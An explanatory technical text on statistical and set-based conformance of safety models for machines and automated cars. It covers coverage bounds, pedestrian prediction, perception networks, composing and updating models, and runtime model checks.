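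The split method adjusts only one number on the held-back data, so it has to fix the shape of the prediction set beforehand. In *Multi-Variable Conformal Prediction*, Lützow, Garatti and colleagues (2026) fit the shape and size together on all the calibration data and use scenario theory for the guarantee. They predicted the position of a vehicle at an intersection, with 2,000 calibration points and a target of 95% coverage at a confidence of $1-10^{-6}$. Every method they tried reached the target in all 500 runs. For predictions three seconds ahead, the jointly fitted ellipses averaged 5.64 in size, compared with 6.82 when the split method held back half of the points and 7.55 when it held back a quarter. Coverage varies more with fewer held-back points, so the split method has to aim for higher coverage to reach the same confidence.

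The prediction errors at three seconds formed three clusters. A union of three ellipses was about half as large as a single ellipse, at 2.79 with half the data held back and 2.76 with the joint method. But for this shape the joint method relies on a heuristic that its coverage theorem doesn't apply to.

The same effect explains why ConfID's coverage varied more in the version that held back data for rescaling. For the quadrotor's reachset-conformant model, that version used 188 test cases for the fit and 12 for rescaling. Both versions have a theoretical expected coverage of 92%, but the confidence of reaching at least 90% is 72% with rescaling and 86% for the original.

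Fitting everything on one data set works less well when there are many parameters and little data. In *Zono-Conformal Prediction*, Lützow, Eichelbeck and colleagues (2025) place zonotopic uncertainties inside a neural network and size them with a linear program like the one for conformant models. They used a tenth of each data set for calibration. The table gives the coverage that theory guarantees with 90% confidence. The last column is for conformal prediction with a separate interval for each output.

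| Data set | Calibration points | Zono-conformal | Zono-conformal, five outliers dropped | Conformal intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | about 77 | 75% | 51% | 95% |
| Photovoltaic | about 860 | 94% | 90% | 99% |
| Five others | 1,000 each | 98% | 96% | 99.6% |

On the Energy data, the zono-conformal predictor fits about 15 parameters to 77 points, which explains the weak guarantee. Its test coverage was still comparable to the other methods' coverage, and its sets were generally smaller. The reduction in size was largest where the outputs were correlated, as in the Energy and Photovoltaic data, and small on the blog-post data.

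Dropping outliers deserves more caution in a safety proof than in ordinary prediction. A dropped recording shows something the machine did, so the engineer knows of a behaviour that the model may not contain. Unless the recording comes from a sensor fault, an engineer who drops it knowingly gives up conformance.

### Do the test cases represent later use?

The bounds hold for the distribution the test cases came from. Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff point out that if engineers design test cases to excite the system especially well, the guarantee applies to similarly designed tests and not to ordinary operation. In their KUKA experiment, each test case was a random window from one of 34 recorded trajectories, so the guarantee covers further windows from those trajectories but not unrecorded motions.

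It is also easy to overestimate how many test cases are independent. Cutting one long drive into a thousand overlapping pieces doesn't give a thousand independent test cases, because they share the same car, load and weather. For the same reason, the bound for simulation conformance rightly counts each whole trace, rather than each step, as one test case.

A model can have high coverage overall but poor coverage under particular conditions. If 10% of trips are on wet roads, a model that contains every dry trip but only half of the wet ones still has a coverage of 95%. Engineers can fit and test on wet trips separately, but each condition then needs its own data.

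Guarantees from finite data are weaker when the controller is learning, because learning changes which inputs occur. Suppose a model fails on 2% of test cases under the old policy. If the new policy makes each case at most ten times as frequent, the failure rate could be as high as 20%. The old data put no limit on the failure rate for inputs that the old policy never produced. Training may also steer the agent towards the model's errors, for instance if driving closer to an obstacle earns more reward and the model wrongly allows this.

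The safety function also selects actions, so the model can fail more often for the actions carried out than for those proposed. Suppose the model fails for 2% of the proposed actions, and the safety function accepts one in ten. If all the failures are among the accepted actions, the model fails for 20% of the actions that the machine carries out. Failures could plausibly be concentrated among the accepted actions because a reachable set that is too small is more likely to miss the unsafe set and pass the check.

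Engineers can restore the guarantee by freezing the policy, recording new random test cases under it and refitting the model. During learning, the guarantee would no longer hold after each policy update. Wear and weather also change the distribution, even when the policy stays the same. Lützow, Garatti and colleagues leave such shifts to future work, so a machine also needs checks during operation.

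### From one trace to a lifetime

A coverage of 98% applies to one short trace. If a machine runs through one half-second trace after another, a 2% failure rate means its behaviour leaves the model every 25 seconds on average. Most of these departures would be harmless because no obstacle is near, but the safety proof doesn't cover any of them.

Suppose an engineer wants at most a 1% chance of any departure during 10,000 hours of operation. That is 72 million half-second traces, so each may fail with probability at most $1.4\cdot10^{-10}$. With five scaling factors, the first bound requires 36 billion recorded traces, or about 570 years of recording. Longer test cases don't shorten the recording, because the engineer would need five million hour-long ones, which also take about 570 years.

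Coverage also refers to one measured run of each test case, and another run of the same case may leave the model.

A safety proof that relies on uncertainty bounds fitted to random data gives only a statistical guarantee about the machine. With a stated confidence, at least a stated share of new test cases from the same distribution stay inside the model, and the machine is safe in those cases. In the remaining cases, the safety function may accept an unsafe action, which its definition forbids. The reachable sets are still proved for the model, but the model's coverage of the machine's behaviour is only estimated. The guarantee is hard only if the bounds come from something other than sampling, such as a physical limit, and are correct.

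### Searching for counterexamples

Random tests are also inefficient at finding rare failures, as the example of tyres on ice showed. A directed search, like the ones by Althoff and Dolan or Abbas and colleagues, uses each result to choose the next test. It measures how close the output came to the edge of the model's reachable set, then changes the inputs to bring the next output closer to that edge. For the car model without air drag, faster tests give larger errors, so such a search would soon be testing at motorway speeds.

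A search for non-conformant behaviour needs test results that show when the system is getting closer to failure. If a gripper holds its load perfectly until the pressure drops below a threshold, tests at higher pressures give no hint of the failure. A search that finds no violation is therefore weak evidence of conformance unless it covered the inputs systematically.

When a counterexample refutes the model, an engineer can add it to the data and refit, but the scenario bounds no longer apply to the enlarged data set because the engineer didn't draw the counterexample at random. Refitting may also shrink one uncertainty while enlarging another, so the new model can exclude behaviours that the old one contained.

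An engineer can keep a statistical guarantee in two ways. The first is to start from the model fitted to random data and only enlarge its scaling factors until it contains the counterexample. For a linear model, the enlarged model contains everything the old one did, so the old bound still holds. The second is to refit freely and then test the finished model on fresh random test cases. If it passes 684 of them without a failure, its coverage is at least 98% with confidence $1-10^{-6}$. This takes fewer test cases than the 1,160 for fitting the pendulum model, because nothing is fitted to the fresh data. After a failure, the engineer has to change the model and draw a new test set.

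### Simulation and the rules for automated driving

Engineers often search for counterexamples in a simulator, where a crash harms no one. Real driving can't provide enough evidence of very low accident rates. The European Union's Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, on the approval of fully automated vehicles, gives $10^{-7}$ deaths per hour of operation as an indicative criterion. A fleet would need to drive about 30 million hours without a death to show, from driving alone and with 95% confidence, that its rate is no higher than this.

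The regulation therefore accepts simulation as evidence, but the manufacturer must show that the simulator is credible. The assessment covers what the simulator can do, its accuracy, the correctness of its data and algorithms, the training its users need, and its fitness for purpose. The United Nations guidelines for validating automated driving, known as the New Assessment/Test Method, use the same framework. Manufacturers compare simulated results with physical tests. They must also estimate the uncertainty in the simulator's inputs, parameters and structure, determine how it affects the results, and add suitable safety margins.

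These margins play a similar role to the uncertainty set of a safety model. But comparing a simulator with physical tests doesn't necessarily check containment. If the accuracy measure only compares averages, a simulator can pass even if many real stops are longer than it predicts.

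## How can a model cover other people and learned perception?

A model of everything a car's brakes, tyres and engine can do can still leave out the pedestrian who steps in front of the car. Whether they collide depends on how both move, so the safety model has to include the car's surroundings too.

The identification methods of the previous sections don't transfer easily to people. Engineers can choose a robot arm's inputs but not a pedestrian's, which are her own decisions to speed up, turn or stop. They can't repeat a test either, because she may wait at the kerb today and cross tomorrow. The laws of mechanics describe how her muscle forces move her but don't determine those forces. Engineers can, however, bound how fast people move and how sharply they change speed.

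*Set-based Prediction of Traffic Participants Considering Occlusions and Traffic Rules* (Koschi and Althoff, 2020) builds a model from such limits and computes every position that a road user could occupy under them. Other methods predict a few likely paths or a probability distribution, which usually don't strictly bound what a road user may do. In the notation of the earlier sections, the road user's decisions are the disturbance $w_k$ and the limits define the uncertainty set.

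### Physical limits and traffic rules

The car's sensors supply a set of possible positions, speeds and headings for each road user. Several simple models then compute where that road user could be. One limits only acceleration, by default to 8 m/s² for motor vehicles, 3.5 m/s² for bicycles and 1 m/s² for pedestrians. Another limits only speed. A third moves vehicles along their lanes at up to 1.2 times the speed limit. Each model allows more than the real road user can do, so the true position lies in the intersection of the computed sets. Koschi and Althoff compute the sets for whole time intervals, which also covers the moments between time steps.

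Some of the limits come from the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic. The prediction excludes places that a road user could reach only by leaving the road, travelling the wrong way in a lane, ignoring someone's right of way or merging too close in front of the automated car. The program must err toward excluding too little, because excluding a place that a vehicle may lawfully occupy would break containment.

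Removing the forbidden places at each time step is safe, but it leaves some places that a car could not legally reach. For example, if a sign forbids overtaking, the lane ahead of a slow lorry is still a legal place to drive, but a car behind the lorry could get there only by overtaking. *Fully Automated Verification of Linear Time-Invariant Systems against Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2023) uses a scene with a no-passing sign to compare this naive method with one that keeps only the legal behaviours.

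In every planning cycle, the program checks the measured road users against its assumptions. If a car exceeds the assumed top speed, the program raises the limit for that car to the measured speed plus a margin. If a car reverses, the program stops assuming that this car won't reverse. Dropping an assumption enlarges the predicted set and leaves the automated car less room to drive, according to CommonRoad's *SPOT*, the web page of the prediction software.

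Road users may also be hidden behind a parked van or beyond the range of the sensors. Koschi and Althoff place imaginary road users, called *phantoms*, wherever a hidden one could emerge and affect the car, and give them every speed that the limits allow. At a simulated intersection in Munich, this added three vehicles, two cyclists and 24 stationary obstacles. The traffic rules limit the phantoms too. *Don’t double it* (2026) describes how some early methods without such limits assumed an infinitely long vehicle emerging at maximum speed, which can bring an automated car to a permanent halt in dense traffic.

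### A pedestrian near the kerb

Koschi, Pek and colleagues, in *Set-Based Prediction of Pedestrians in Urban Environments Considering Formalized Traffic Rules*, limit a pedestrian to a speed of 2 m/s and an acceleration of 0.6 m/s². Suppose she walks straight towards the road at 1.4 m/s and the kerb is 4.5 m away. If $s$ is how far the centre of her body has moved along this line after $t$ seconds, the acceleration limit gives

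$$|s - 1.4\,t| \le \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 0.6\,t^2 .$$

She can reach 2 m/s after one second at the earliest. From then on, the speed limit adds the condition

$$|s - 1.4| \le 0.3 + 2\,(t-1).$$

After two seconds, the first condition allows 1.6 to 4.0 m and the second allows −0.9 to 3.7 m, so she has moved between 1.6 and 3.7 m. Her body has a radius of 0.35 m, so its front is at most 4.05 m from where she started and hasn't reached the kerb, but it could after about 2.2 s. On these limits alone, a car driving close to the kerb has to pass her line of travel before then or be able to stop short of that line.

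Almost everyone on a pavement could be in the road within a few seconds, so Koschi and colleagues add traffic rules. Unless the pedestrian has priority, the model assumes that she will stay on the pavement, which leaves the whole road free. It drops this assumption once she can no longer stop before the road. Walking at 1.4 m/s and decelerating at 0.6 m/s², she needs $1.4^2/(2\cdot 0.6) = 1.63$ m to stop, so the assumption is dropped when her centre is about 2 m from the kerb. The prediction then includes the part of the road where she would come to a halt. If she goes further, the model adds a 2 m wide corridor straight across the road.

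From the 2 m mark, she could be in the road in just under one second. Suppose that when she is at this mark, a car 4.5 m long is 11 m from her line of travel and driving at 50 km/h. It needs 12 m to stop when braking at 8 m/s², or 1.1 s to drive past at its current speed, so it may hit her unless it can swerve. Relying on the rule kept the road available to the car, but the rule stopped applying too late for the car to avoid her by braking.

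### Testing the limits on recorded people

Koschi and colleagues compared their physical limits with the recorded paths of 11 pedestrians filmed from a moving vehicle and 389 in a street in Zurich. The predicted sets contained every recorded position. For the first 11, however, the researchers allowed for measurement errors of up to 0.96 m in position and 1.5 m/s in speed, which enlarges the sets and makes containment easier. The Zurich data are stronger evidence because the allowances were at most 0.3 m and 0.15 m/s. But even if those 389 people were a random sample, the result would only show with 95% confidence that fewer than about 0.8% of similar pedestrians leave their predicted sets. The recordings showed people walking, so the comparison couldn't test whether the limits cover someone who runs.

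Koschi and Althoff later ran the prediction in a BMW on public roads near Munich, during four drives along a 17 km route. The program had to raise the pedestrian speed limit of 2 m/s for 5.83% of pedestrian detections, to 3.39 m/s on average and 6.78 m/s at most. It raised the pedestrian acceleration limit of 1 m/s² for 6.91% of pedestrian detections, but the motor vehicle acceleration limit of 8 m/s² for only 0.03% of motor vehicle detections. Koschi and Althoff attribute most violations of their assumptions to large measurement errors or incomplete maps, and the rest to road users who actually broke them. In 31% of cyclist detections, the program dropped the assumption about where the cyclist would ride, for example because the map had no lane for cyclists.

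In all these cases, the original limits failed to contain what the car measured. The program corrects its prediction only after a violation, and by then the car may have made a decision based on the smaller set. If a pedestrian starts to run, the important question is whether the car has kept at least as much distance as she can cover before the next update.

The same approach works for people near industrial robots, and Koschi and Althoff report that engineers have verified robots using set-based prediction of human body parts. The 2 m/s limit for pedestrians comes from ISO 13855, a machine safety standard that covers how fast parts of the human body approach a machine. If a robot takes 0.3 s to stop, a hand moving at 2 m/s can travel 0.6 m before it does. The robot must therefore begin to stop before the hand comes within 0.6 m of the space the robot will move through. Arm length also limits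 how far the hand can move from the shoulder. A test of the speed limit on recorded motion would have to include sudden grabs and stumbles, because recordings of calm assembly work couldn't show whether the limit holds for them.

Recorded data can also shrink the sets. *Data-Driven Reachability Analysis of Pedestrians Using Behavior Modes* (2023) sorts recorded paths by type of behaviour and computes reachable sets for each type. These sets are smaller than sets computed from all the paths together, but they are reliable only if the program recognises the behaviour correctly and the pedestrian keeps to it. *FloCOS* (2026) trains a model to predict the areas that surrounding vehicles will occupy. It measures how often these areas contain the vehicle at every step up to a chosen time, and separately evaluates their size. Such a predictor may give a car more room than worst-case limits do, but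 it provides no hard guarantee.

### Legal and passive safety

Even a model with correct limits can't make a car absolutely safe, since another driver may crash into it while it stands still. As Krasowski and colleagues note, engineers therefore often weaken the specification to exclude collisions that other agents make inevitable.

*Legal safety* requires that the car never cause an accident. The proof must show that the car's planned motion avoids every place that others could occupy while obeying traffic rules. If all road users met this requirement, there would be no collisions. *Passive safety* requires the car to be at rest before any collision. It doesn't depend on who is at fault, which makes it useful where there are few traffic rules. However, a car that stops in the fast lane of a motorway can satisfy it and still cause a crash.

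Koschi and Althoff tested passive safety with a BMW in a car park. The car drove at 2 m/s and accepted a new plan only if it could stop within 1.6 s without entering any area a pedestrian might reach. When a pedestrian blocked its path, the car found no acceptable new plan, so it followed the previous one and stopped. It drove on after he walked away.

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, the rule set introduced earlier, uses its safe distances to determine who is responsible for a collision. It prescribes acceptable behaviour for the automated car. Koschi and Althoff consider their own specification consistent with it, though theirs describes acceptable behaviour for everyone else. In *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization*, Pek and Althoff object that Responsibility-Sensitive Safety assumes other people follow common-sense rules,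 which they may not, and that it lacks a formal specification, which makes it hard to check a car's plans during the drive.

The first objection partly applies to set-based prediction, which also starts by assuming that people obey rules. The advantage of set-based prediction is that it considers every lawful manoeuvre, including a sudden lane change or full braking, and stops assuming that a road user will obey a rule once they break it.

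### Keeping an emergency manoeuvre ready

Pek and Althoff use these predictions to check the plans of any motion planner, including a learned one. Their program finds the last moment on the intended path at which the car could still avoid every predicted set, and plans an emergency manoeuvre from there. Like the fallback plan of a safety function, the manoeuvre must end in a permanently safe state. The car follows the intended path only if the program has found such a manoeuvre. If the program can't find one in the next planning cycle, the car can still carry out the previous manoeuvre.

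They carried out 127 experiments with a BMW 7 Series. In one, a deliberately bad planner chose random speeds and made the car swerve from side to side, and the emergency manoeuvre stopped the car in front of a foam vehicle. In others, the car swerved around a simulated vehicle that had cut in and around a foam pedestrian. The car remained safe in every experiment, though real drivers and pedestrians could behave in ways these staged scenes didn't include.

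To see how often the system would intervene in ordinary traffic, Pek and Althoff recorded four drives by a human driver and checked the driver's actions afterwards. In the drive with the most interventions, the program verified 6,056 of 6,157 situations, or 98.4%. They examined the other 101 by hand and judged 47 of the interventions justified. The driver was too close to the vehicle ahead in 26 of these, the car's information about its surroundings was too uncertain in 18, and a pedestrian suddenly entered the road in three.

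The other 54 were false alarms. Of these, 33 occurred because the model had no right-of-way rules, so the prediction allowed, for instance, an oncoming car to turn across the road. Numerical failures in the planner caused 14, and the remaining seven came from one vehicle that had left the mapped area. The longest unnecessary intervention would have lasted 1.75 s and reduced the car's speed by 30%. Adding right-of-way rules would remove many of these false alarms, but the guarantee would then also depend on other drivers giving way.

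Pek, Manzinger, Koschi and Althoff published a larger study in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2020. According to *Security software for autonomous vehicles*, a Technical University of Munich news release, their software predicts all lawful movements three to six seconds ahead and lets the car follow only routes with an emergency manoeuvre available. They tested it in a virtual environment built from data recorded during drives in Munich. In the release, Althoff reports that the software prevented accidents, brought the car to a safe stop in emergencies and didn't impair its driving performance. *Self-driving cars drive more safely with new algorithm*, a Scimex summary for journalists, adds that the software never suggested an unsafe route when the researchers replayed real traffic incidents, but that it works only if human drivers drive legally. Replays are also limited because recorded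 road users can't react when the automated car behaves differently from the car that made the recording.

### Foreseeable misbehaviour

People cross at red lights often enough that a careful driver expects it. A proof that excludes such behaviour may show that the car wouldn't be to blame for a collision, but it does little to protect the pedestrian. Koschi and Althoff reply that a guarantee under legal assumptions is better than none, and that most probabilistic methods offer none. Also, no vehicle can avoid every collision that others might cause.

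This is a good reply to anyone who demands absolute safety, but it is weaker when the car could have avoided the collision by slowing down earlier, as in the example of the pedestrian near the kerb. Koschi and colleagues themselves cite a Vienna Convention provision requiring drivers to take precautions to avoid endangering pedestrians, even those who break the rules, so the car may have driven unlawfully even if the pedestrian was at fault.

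Engineers can choose which rules to assume people will follow. Koschi and colleagues suggest that a program that recognises a child playing beside the road could drop the assumption that the child will stay off it. The car would then slow down before the child broke any rule. For other pedestrians, engineers would have to weigh how often people break a rule and how much warning they give against the delay from driving more cautiously.

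### Cameras and neural networks

Each prediction starts from what the car has detected. Koschi and Althoff define the field of view as the area in which the car is guaranteed to detect all other road users. Many automated vehicles detect them with neural networks that interpret camera images, and nobody can state in terms of pixels what such a network has to do. Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues (2021), in *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception*, describe the resulting control loop as

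$$p_t = s(x_t, e), \qquad z_t = h(p_t), \qquad u_t = g(z_t), \qquad x_{t+1} = f(x_t, u_t).$$

The camera $s$ produces an image $p_t$ that depends on the vehicle's state $x_t$ and on conditions $e$ such as lighting and road surface. The network $h$ turns the image into an estimate $z_t$, for example of the car's distance from the centre of its lane. The controller $g$ then sets the steering angle $u_t$.

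Hsieh and colleagues avoid analysing the camera and the network by replacing both with a function $M(x,e)$, which returns a set of possible estimates for each state $x$ and environmental conditions $e$. If this set always contains the network's actual estimate, a safety proof that uses $M$ also holds for the system with the network. The set can be narrow on a well-lit road and wide where glare makes the lane markings hard to see, whereas a single noise bound would have to cover the worst case everywhere.

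Hsieh and colleagues fit the centre of each set to the network's estimates by linear regression, separately for different parts of the state space. They choose the set's size by analysing the controller's code and computing the largest set of estimates with which the system stays safe, rather than from the network's errors. The model is therefore safe by construction, but it may not contain all of the network's behaviour. They measure how closely the two match but don't try to prove containment.

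Hsieh and colleagues tested the method in simulation on a lane-keeping car and a robot that drives between rows of corn, under varied lighting, road and crop conditions. Under some conditions, the match exceeded 90%. In parts of the state space it was poor, which they attribute to the strict requirement on every step. Suppose the requirement is that the car never moves further from the lane centre. When the car is 0.5 m off centre, an error of 0.1 m in the estimate doesn't change the steering direction. When it is 0.05 m to the left of the centre, the same error can make it appear to be on the right, so it steers further left. Near the centre the model can therefore allow only tiny errors, and even a good network will often make larger ones without any real danger. The match improved when they divided the state space more finely, narrowed the range of conditions or changed the requirement.

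A match of 90% is far from conformance. A single estimate outside the set may be harmless if the next one is good, but glare or a worn lane marking can cause a long run of similar errors.

Engineers can also size the set from measured errors, for instance by applying conformal prediction to images with known correct answers. The set may then be too large for the safety proof to succeed, and its coverage holds only under conditions similar to those in the images. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) therefore builds a model of perception from sample runs, derives a safety guarantee from that model, and validates the guarantee for the environment where the system will operate.

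Another approach calculates which images the camera could produce. Many verification methods let each pixel vary by a small amount, but a slight turn of the camera can change many pixels a great deal. Estornell, Jung and Everett (2025), in *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations*, describe such changes with geometric transformations. They start from a set of possible states and bound the images the camera could produce, then the controller's outputs, and then the next reachable states. They prove that these sets contain all behaviour their image model allows. Rain on the lens or an object missing from that model could still produce an image outside the bounds.

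None of these error models covers a pedestrian whom the network fails to detect. Widening the set of possible distances to a detected person doesn't help, because the controller's input contains no person at all. This is the missing-variable problem again. Engineers could treat poorly visible areas as hidden and place phantom pedestrians in them, but only where they know detection is unreliable.

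## Does conformance survive when parts are combined or changed?

The camera, network, controller and vehicle in the previous section's control loop often come from different teams or suppliers, and each may have several versions. With five parts in four versions each, engineers could build 1,024 different machines, far too many to test. Identifying a conformant model of each version, 20 in all, and connecting the models in the same way as the parts would be much easier. Lützow and colleagues prove that connecting reachset-conformant models in this way produces a reachset-conformant model of the whole system, and demonstrate the approach on a car brake.

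### Chains, parallel parts and loops

If the model of every part is reachset-conformant, the combined model is too. The paper's theorem establishes this for three kinds of connection. In a chain, each part's output is the next part's input. Parallel parts share an input and together determine the output. In a feedback loop, a part's past outputs influence its later inputs. A combination can itself be part of a larger one, so the result extends to any block diagram built from these connections.

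Feedback has to be strictly causal, meaning the input at step $k$ depends only on outputs up to step $k-1$. Otherwise an output could influence itself within the same step, and the proof, which works forward in time, would be circular. A digital controller that reads a sensor and acts one step later meets this condition.

According to Rausch and Oehlerking, Tabuada and colleagues had already shown that simulation relations between parts can be used to construct one for the whole system. The new theorem does the same for a weaker relation, which engineers can test without measuring internal states.

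The proof for a chain is short. In a brake, a hydraulic unit turns a commanded pressure into pressure at the caliper, the clamp that presses the pads against the disc. Friction then turns this pressure into braking torque. Let $\mathcal{P}_T$ be the set of pressure sequences that the real hydraulic unit can produce. Let $\mathcal{P}_M$ be the set of all sequences one can form by picking, at each step, any pressure in the hydraulic model's reachable set for that step. The hydraulic model is conformant, so $\mathcal{P}_T \subseteq \mathcal{P}_M$. If $F_T$ and $F_M$ give the torques that the real friction part and its model can reach at each step, then

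$$F_T(\mathcal{P}_T) \subseteq F_M(\mathcal{P}_T) \subseteq F_M(\mathcal{P}_M).$$

The first inclusion holds because the friction model is conformant for every pressure sequence, and the second because allowing more inputs can only add outputs. The same argument applies to each part of a longer chain in turn, and to each time step of a feedback loop.

Engineers need only a set that contains everything a signal could become on its way between two parts. If a pressure signal can change by up to 0.5 bar, they widen the set by 0.5 bar in each direction. Lützow and colleagues call this a mild requirement because interface specifications supply such bounds. But specifications may leave out physical side effects. For example, a hot disc can heat the brake fluid and change how the hydraulic unit behaves. If the block diagram lacks this connection, the theorem doesn't apply to the real brake, however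 good the models of its parts are.

### Why joining the equations can fail

The set $\mathcal{P}_M$ usually contains sequences that the hydraulic model can't produce in a single run, and the proof relies on them. In the example by Roehm and colleagues, a model whose output stays constant during each run is reachset-conformant to a system whose output is a sine wave. Suppose a second part reports how much its input has changed since the previous step. If the equations of the two models are joined, the predicted change is always zero, which is wrong for the real system. If the reachable set of each step, from −1 to 1, is passed on instead, the predicted change lies between −2 and 2, a range that includes the true change.

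Joining the equations of a chain is safe if the second part's output depends only on its current input. It is also safe if the first model is trace-conformant, because that model can then produce the real sequence.

In a feedback loop, passing on separate sets can make the prediction useless. Suppose a cart starts at 0 and follows

$$x_k = x_{k-1} + u_k + w_k, \qquad u_k = -0.5\,x_{k-1}, \qquad |w_k| \le 0.1 \text{ m}.$$

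The controller halves the cart's distance from the start at every step, so the cart never gets further away than 0.2 m. With separate sets, the position that determines the controller's command no longer has to match the cart's actual position, so the prediction includes commands that push the cart further away. The half-width of the predicted set grows as $r_k = 1.5\,r_{k-1} + 0.1$ and reaches 11.3 m after ten steps. The prediction still contains the true behaviour, but it is too wide to prove much about the cart. Joining the equations gives the correct 0.2 m, but an engineer can rely on this only if the cart's model is trace-conformant, not just reachset-conformant.

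*Towards composition of conformant systems* (2015) studies feedback loops under a definition of conformance based on closeness. Its result requires a small-gain condition, which limits how much the loop can amplify an error. The containment theorem doesn't require this condition, but its sets can grow very large when the loop amplifies errors strongly.

### Adding up the coverage bounds

A combined model of fitted parts can miss a new test case only if the model of at least one part misses it. The probability of a miss is therefore at most the sum of the probabilities for the parts, even if the misses are related. If engineers fit $d_i$ scaling factors for part $i$, using $n$ test cases for each part, the earlier coverage bound becomes

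$$\mathbb{E}[\eta] \ge 1 - \frac{\sum_i d_i}{n+1}.$$

Two parts with five scaling factors each and 999 test cases would have an expected coverage of at least 99%. Fitting all ten factors together on 999 recordings of the complete system gives the same bound.

The bounds combine only if each part's test cases are exchangeable with the conditions it will meet in the whole system. Constant-pressure tests used to fit a friction model don't meet this requirement if the hydraulic unit delivers a pressure that rises and overshoots. Lützow and colleagues suggest matching the tests at the interfaces, so that the friction tests use pressures produced by the hydraulic unit.

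This reduces the benefit of testing parts separately. In a chain, the friction team can replay recordings from the hydraulic team. But in a feedback loop, each part's inputs depend on the other parts' responses, so realistic inputs are hard to obtain before someone connects the parts. The containment theorem doesn't need matching test cases, but it assumes every part's model is conformant for all admissible inputs, which finite data can't establish.

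### A brake on a test bench

Before each of the eight brake tests mentioned earlier, Lützow and colleagues conditioned the disc and pad with 20 gentler brake applications. They then braked once from 100 km/h with a commanded pressure of 54 bar and recorded 1.5 s of data. Combining all the tests' temperature ranges and surface conditions (dry, wet or corroded) gives 96 cases, and a conventional workflow would need a separate model for each.

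They first modelled the whole brake with physical equations and six uncertain terms. A single deterministic model fitted to six of the tests had a mean squared pressure error more than seven times that of any model fitted to one test. Adding uncertainty gave a model whose reachable sets contained all six tests and the two held back for checking.

However, the two held-back tests were fairly easy. Both used a dry disc at 25 to 50 °C, while the fitting data included the wet, corroded and hottest discs. Even if the tests had been a random sample, two successes would show only that coverage is above 22%, with 95% confidence.

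Next, Lützow and colleagues treated the hydraulic unit as a black box. They trained a neural network with 16 hidden neurons to predict the next caliper pressure from the last ten measured and commanded pressures. They allowed uncertainty in each hidden neuron's bias, in the predicted pressure and in the measured pressure, but the fit made only two of these 18 uncertainties nonzero. The resulting sets contained every recorded pressure but were wider than those of the physical model.

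They also fitted a friction model that predicts torque from measured pressure, and connected it to the network. The combined model predicts torque from the commanded pressure and the first few pressure measurements. Joining the equations is safe here because the friction model's torque depends on the current pressure but not on earlier pressures. The general rule from Lützow and Althoff still applies, so a proof must over-approximate each part at least as much as the fitting algorithm did.

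The combined model contained the recorded torques, but its sets were wider than those of both the friction model supplied with measured pressures and the physical model of the whole brake. Some extra width is unavoidable when engineers fit the parts separately. Suppose one test shows 56 bar with a friction coefficient of 0.28 and another shows 48 bar with 0.34. The torques differ by 4%. Separate models also allow 56 bar with 0.34 and 48 bar with 0.28, whose torques differ by 42%. Lützow and colleagues plan to reduce the extra width by using correlations between the parts' uncertainties.

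The table shows what the coverage formula gives for each model.

| Model | Fitted bounds | Tests for fitting | Tests held back | Lower bound on expected coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical model of the whole brake | 6 | 6 | 2 | 0.14 |
| Neural network for the hydraulic unit | 18 | 8 | 0 | None |
| Friction | 3 | 8 | 0 | 0.67 |
| Network and friction combined | 21 | 8 | 0 | None |

"None" means the formula gives a negative number. Even the positive values are too high, because the researchers chose the operating conditions deliberately and used the same tests to fit both the nominal models and the uncertainty bounds. For the combined model, an expected coverage of 99% would require 2,099 suitable test cases.

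All eight tests also used the same commanded pressure, so they don't measure how well the network predicts gentle or repeated braking. Lützow and colleagues acknowledge that practically useful guarantees would need considerably more tests, with varying inputs. They also suggest covering different hydraulic units and calipers by replacing the delay and piston area with ranges, but they report no tests of other hardware.

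The containment theorem doesn't depend on these experiments. The brake study shows that engineers can apply the method to real hardware, but it gives almost no evidence of how often the models would contain new behaviour. The combined model in particular was not tested on unseen data.

### Updating a model

Machines change during development, and refitting every model after each change takes time. Lützow and colleagues instead keep the nominal equations and update the uncertainty set $\mathcal{W}$ to a new set $\mathcal{W}'$. The update method depends on whether the system has changed and whether new data are available.

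If engineers have collected more data from an unchanged system, they look for the smallest update with $\mathcal{W}' \supseteq \mathcal{W}$ that also covers the new recordings. The new reachable sets contain the old ones, so the model still covers the earlier data and engineers don't need to reprocess them.

If the system has changed and new data exist, the requirement becomes $\mathcal{W}' \supseteq \lambda\mathcal{W}$, with $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 (Lützow and Althoff, 2025, *Recursive Identification of Reachset-Conformant Models using Constraint Underapproximation*). Setting $\lambda = 0$ discards the old set. With $\lambda = 0.99$, each bound can shrink by at most 1% per update, so halving it takes at least 69 updates. The updated model contains all the new recordings but may no longer contain all the old ones.

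If the system has changed and there are no new data, engineers enlarge $\mathcal{W}$ by a margin based on judgement and repeat the safety check. This is quick but gives no statistical guarantee, and the true behaviour may still lie outside the enlarged sets.

Lützow and colleagues doubled the proportional gain of the brake's pressure controller, which makes it respond more strongly to a pressure error, and recorded one new test. Between 0.2 and 0.4 s, the pressure rose faster than the old model allowed. If a car's brakes respond sooner than predicted, a proof about the car behind it may no longer hold.

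The update used $\lambda = 0.99$ and only the new recording. It raised the bound on the pressure response from 1.30 to 1.71 and the bound on the torque error from 0.27 to 0.73. The sharp rise in the torque bound is surprising because the change was to the pressure controller, and the fit may again have assigned an error to the wrong source. The updated model contains the new test because it was fitted to it. With six bounds and only one test recorded after the change, the coverage formula gives no guarantee for the next test.

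In a combined model, engineers can update only the part that changed, provided the other parts' models are conformant for the new signals they receive. The doubled gain also changes the input to the friction part, because pressure now rises faster than in the tests used to fit the friction model. That model may still be conformant, but its old coverage bound no longer applies, so the friction part needs new tests even though nobody changed it. Engineers can plan these tests for a software release, but wear can change a part unnoticed.

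## How can a running system detect that its model has failed?

A running machine can check its safety model after each step by comparing the new measurement with what the model allowed. If the model couldn't have produced the change from the previous measurement, the model is wrong. The cause may be a worn part, an unusual gust of wind or an error that was in the model from the start.

A runtime check covers only the present run up to the latest measurement, whereas conformance covers every test case. However, the runtime check requires no assumption about how engineers chose their tests.

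### A monitor for a cart

Suppose a cart follows

$$x_{k+1} = x_k + u_k + w_k, \qquad |w_k| \le \alpha,$$

where $u_k$ is the commanded move. The step from $x_k$ to $x_{k+1}$ was possible if some disturbance within the bound explains it. Only one value of $w_k$ fits the equation, so the condition is

$$|x_{k+1} - x_k - u_k| \le \alpha.$$

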